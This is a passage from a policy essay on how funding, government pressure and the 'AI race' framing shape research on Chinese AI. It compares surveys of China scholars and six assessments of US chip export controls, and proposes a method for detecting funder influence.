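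The database has a bigger gap for research on Chinese AI, because it tracks money from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors but not from foundations or technology companies. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, more than twice what the database shows all Pentagon contractors giving to 75 think tanks in 2024. Readers can find Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among CSET's donors only because CSET chooses to publish a list. Nobody seems to keep a comparable record of technology companies' gifts across the field.

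### What officials cite and newspapers repeat

Schneider cited a 2014 study in which more than 200 senior foreign-policy officials rated newspapers about as useful as classified information. A mistake or omission in the press can therefore reach the people who make policy. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found that journalists rarely disclosed that an expert they quoted worked for a think tank with defence-industry funding, even when the expert recommended policies that would benefit the industry. Witnesses in Congress do not usually volunteer such information either, according to the Quincy Institute. Freeman studied coverage of Ukraine, and disclosure could be more or less common in reporting on Chinese AI.

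Legislators also hear directly from companies that sell AI to the armed forces. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Both companies wanted a larger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both men may well have believed what they said, but the subcommittee had chosen a witness who stood to gain from alarm about China.

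In early 2024, the Princeton political scientist Rory Truex wrote in *Researching China in Hard Times* that it was unclear whether the US government valued his field's expertise or wanted "voices that already confirm its assumptions". He also complained of "China experts" who knew no Mandarin and treated their lack of contact with China as proof of their loyalty.

The evidence from AI is mixed. Pentagon officials quoted CSET's finding that a popular estimate of Chinese research spending was about ten times too high, even though it weakened the case for urgency. But the think-tank report *Red Lines* repeated an alarming but outdated figure about how easily attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents. Both cases are about which findings people chose to cite, so they don't show that officials' preferences changed what an analyst found.

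### Pressure from China

The Chinese government can also affect research by deciding who gets a visa, enters an archive or interviews an official. Two surveys have measured how scholars respond. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of social scientists in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) adapts the questionnaire for Japan and includes far more scholars of literature and philosophy.

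| | Greitens and Truex | Ito and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May and June 2018 | March 2025 |
| Complete replies | 562 of 1,967 (28.6%) | 362 of 574 (63.1%) |
| Authorities approached the scholar's Chinese contacts | 12% | 7.7% |
| Described a project in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Moved a project towards something less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Abandoned work because it was sensitive | 15.5% | 10.5% |

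In the 2018 survey, 9% of scholars said that Chinese authorities had questioned them in the previous ten years, often in what is euphemistically called an "invitation to tea". About 5% of those who were not Chinese citizens reported trouble getting a visa, and 12 people believed China had banned them. Of those who used archives, 26% had been refused access.

Beijing selects who can do research in China by refusing visas. Self-censorship is a form of influence, and its clearest sign is the projects that scholars wanted to do but abandoned. Rewording a proposal is more ambiguous, because many respondents said they chose their words carefully to protect Chinese interviewees, and saw this as quite different from changing their conclusions.

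Greitens and Truex report that about 70% of respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field, though they also give the figure as 68%. The figure reflects opinions about colleagues, and many respondents denied censoring themselves. Some thought repression had made research more critical of the party, because scholars are drawn to whatever it tries to hide.

The scholars considered tenure, promotion and funding greater pressures on their work than China. The demands of tenure and promotion were very important to 41% of them and funding to 35%, compared with 20% for political pressure from China. Eight percent believed politics had affected a decision about their funding, and most of these decisions came from outside grant-makers.

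This may have changed since 2018. Truex doubted that the results still held after the pandemic and China's new security rules. In the Japanese survey, 32% of scholars said China's detention of researchers had affected their choice of topic. Among those who supervised graduate students, 43.2% had advised their students to take political sensitivity into account, so caution may spread to people who have never had trouble themselves.

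The lower figures in Japan do not prove that conditions have improved. The two samples differ in subject, country and response rate, and scholars with bad experiences may have been more eager to answer in 2018. Ito and colleagues state that about half of the earlier respondents were Chinese citizens, but Greitens and Truex's published subgroup averages imply about one in eight. Neither survey could reach people who had already left the field.

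Neither study included questions about AI. Analysts who read published documents from abroad depend less on access than historians or interviewers do, and the Japanese scholars who worked mainly with literary and philosophical texts reported the fewest problems. Research on military AI is probably more exposed to these problems. Of the 61 scholars in Japan who considered their own work highly sensitive, almost 30% listed the military or security among their subjects.

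### Is it a race?

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at the same hearing. Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that America "has to beat China", and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a January 2025 account by two Axios journalists. They wrote that Biden's senior officials had talked in public about ethics and jobs, but in private had judged every move by whether it kept China from getting ahead.

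Those who defend the term usually argue that the winner will gain lasting power. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before authoritarian states do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists their statements alongside the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. On this view, coming second would be dangerous whether or not Chinese leaders think they are racing.

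Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the word "race" in 2025. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he argued that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world had started as "a fiction" and largely remained one. He found that the stronger versions of this story came almost entirely from the West, while Chinese writers and officials described AI development differently in important respects. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies, which use the Chinese threat to oppose rules they dislike.

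Lobbyists have cited competition with China to oppose state AI laws. In the debate over whether Congress should block such laws, one said that "we're in a race with China" and that a patchwork of state laws would slow America down. Writers in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quoted the remark and objected that the competition has no finish line and that a permanent lead is unlikely because competitors soon copy advances in AI.

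Work from 2026 has mostly added to the criticism of the "AI race" idea. In April, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the race. In June, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* introduced a collection of Cambridge essays against the idea that AI is a zero-sum contest between superpowers. The same month, Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* discussed why the two countries had chosen different strategies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) had already objected that talk of two sides leaves out everyone else, including developing countries.

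Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, took the possibility of a race more seriously. They warned that the United States could lose a race with China, that racing could lead to war, and that both countries could lose control of AI systems much more intelligent than people. For example, a government that feared a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might strike first in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded. They wrote that China did "not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and that American talk of racing might provoke it to start.

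Much of the disagreement comes from using "race" for several different claims. Chinese and American companies are clearly competing, and since issuing the AIDP, the State Council has wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. It is much less certain that China's leaders are trying to build AGI first, because outsiders have to infer their aims from public statements. The claim that the first country to build AGI would gain a permanent advantage is a forecast about technology, which can't be settled by reading Chinese documents. "Competition" fits the evidence about the two states better than "race" does, although "race" fairly describes what the leading companies are doing. Strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3 do not refute Ó hÉigeartaigh, because he was writing more about aims than ability.

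Companies that want fewer rules or more defence contracts benefit from the idea of an AI race with China, while people who want AI development to slow down benefit from discrediting it. Researchers who hope to brief officials also have a practical reason to use the word "race", because officials use it.

### Six assessments of the chip controls

Assessments of how far US export controls slow Chinese AI are a useful test of whether funders determine conclusions. The table compares six from groups with different and overlapping funders.

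| Author | Main funders | Evidence | What it implies about the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, from 2019 | Open Philanthropy | The companies in the chip supply chain | Blocking the best chipmaking machines would hurt China, because only democratic countries make them |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open Philanthropy, among others | Job adverts from six Chinese AI companies | Chinese laboratories still rarely use domestic chips for the most expensive stage of training |
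| ChinaTalk, 2026 | Subscribers, sponsors and donors, who have included Coefficient Giving and Anthropic | Chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and rented computing power | China has only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Investors and customers | An argument about national security | The controls matter and should stay |
| Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026 | Congress | Studies of Chinese open models | Factories can use efficient open models to gather valuable data despite the controls |
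| MERICS, 2025 | Stiftung Mercator and the German government | Chinese policy documents, a code-site search and American research | China is spending heavily to replace American technology, but few developers use its main software substitute |

The first four authors all have some connection to Moskovitz, through Open Philanthropy or his early stake in Anthropic, and their work suggests that the controls hurt China or could do so. His money may not explain that conclusion, since others without it reached similar ones. MERICS, which has German funders, also found that China still depended on American technology. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had no Western funder and little reason to tell Washington that its policy was working, yet he told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

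Analysts with different funders may still rely on the same evidence. MERICS, for example, took some of its evidence about chips from American researchers. Suppose that three analysts each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start. If they judge independently and all agree, the chance that they are right rises to 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If two of them only repeat the third, it stays at 70%. Readers should therefore check for shared sources as well as shared funders.

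The six assessments also conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. China could have an eighth of the world's computing power and still have enough for its factories, as the commission's staff argued. An official would most like to know how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed, but none of the six estimates this. The gap of several months between the best American and Chinese models could be due to chips, money, talent or a combination.

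Agreement among groups with the same funder could mean that the evidence is strong, that the funder chose like-minded people, that its money changed their views, or that they read one another's work. Disagreement is more informative, because if two grantees publish opposite answers, the funder did not impose one on that question. Even then, they may share assumptions that came from the funder or from Washington. For example, all six assessments fit easily into a debate about how to keep America ahead, and none examines whether the controls make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety.

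To detect influence, researchers would need to know what analysts thought before they were paid. A foundation could ask applicants to record forecasts on questions such as the chip controls, then two years later ask the same questions of applicants it had narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. If the two groups started with similar views and only the funded one moved towards the foundation's position, that would be good evidence of influence. If the successful applicants already agreed with the foundation more than the others did, that would show selection. Coefficient Giving makes enough grants for AI governance to try this, though it might need several years of applications for a useful sample.
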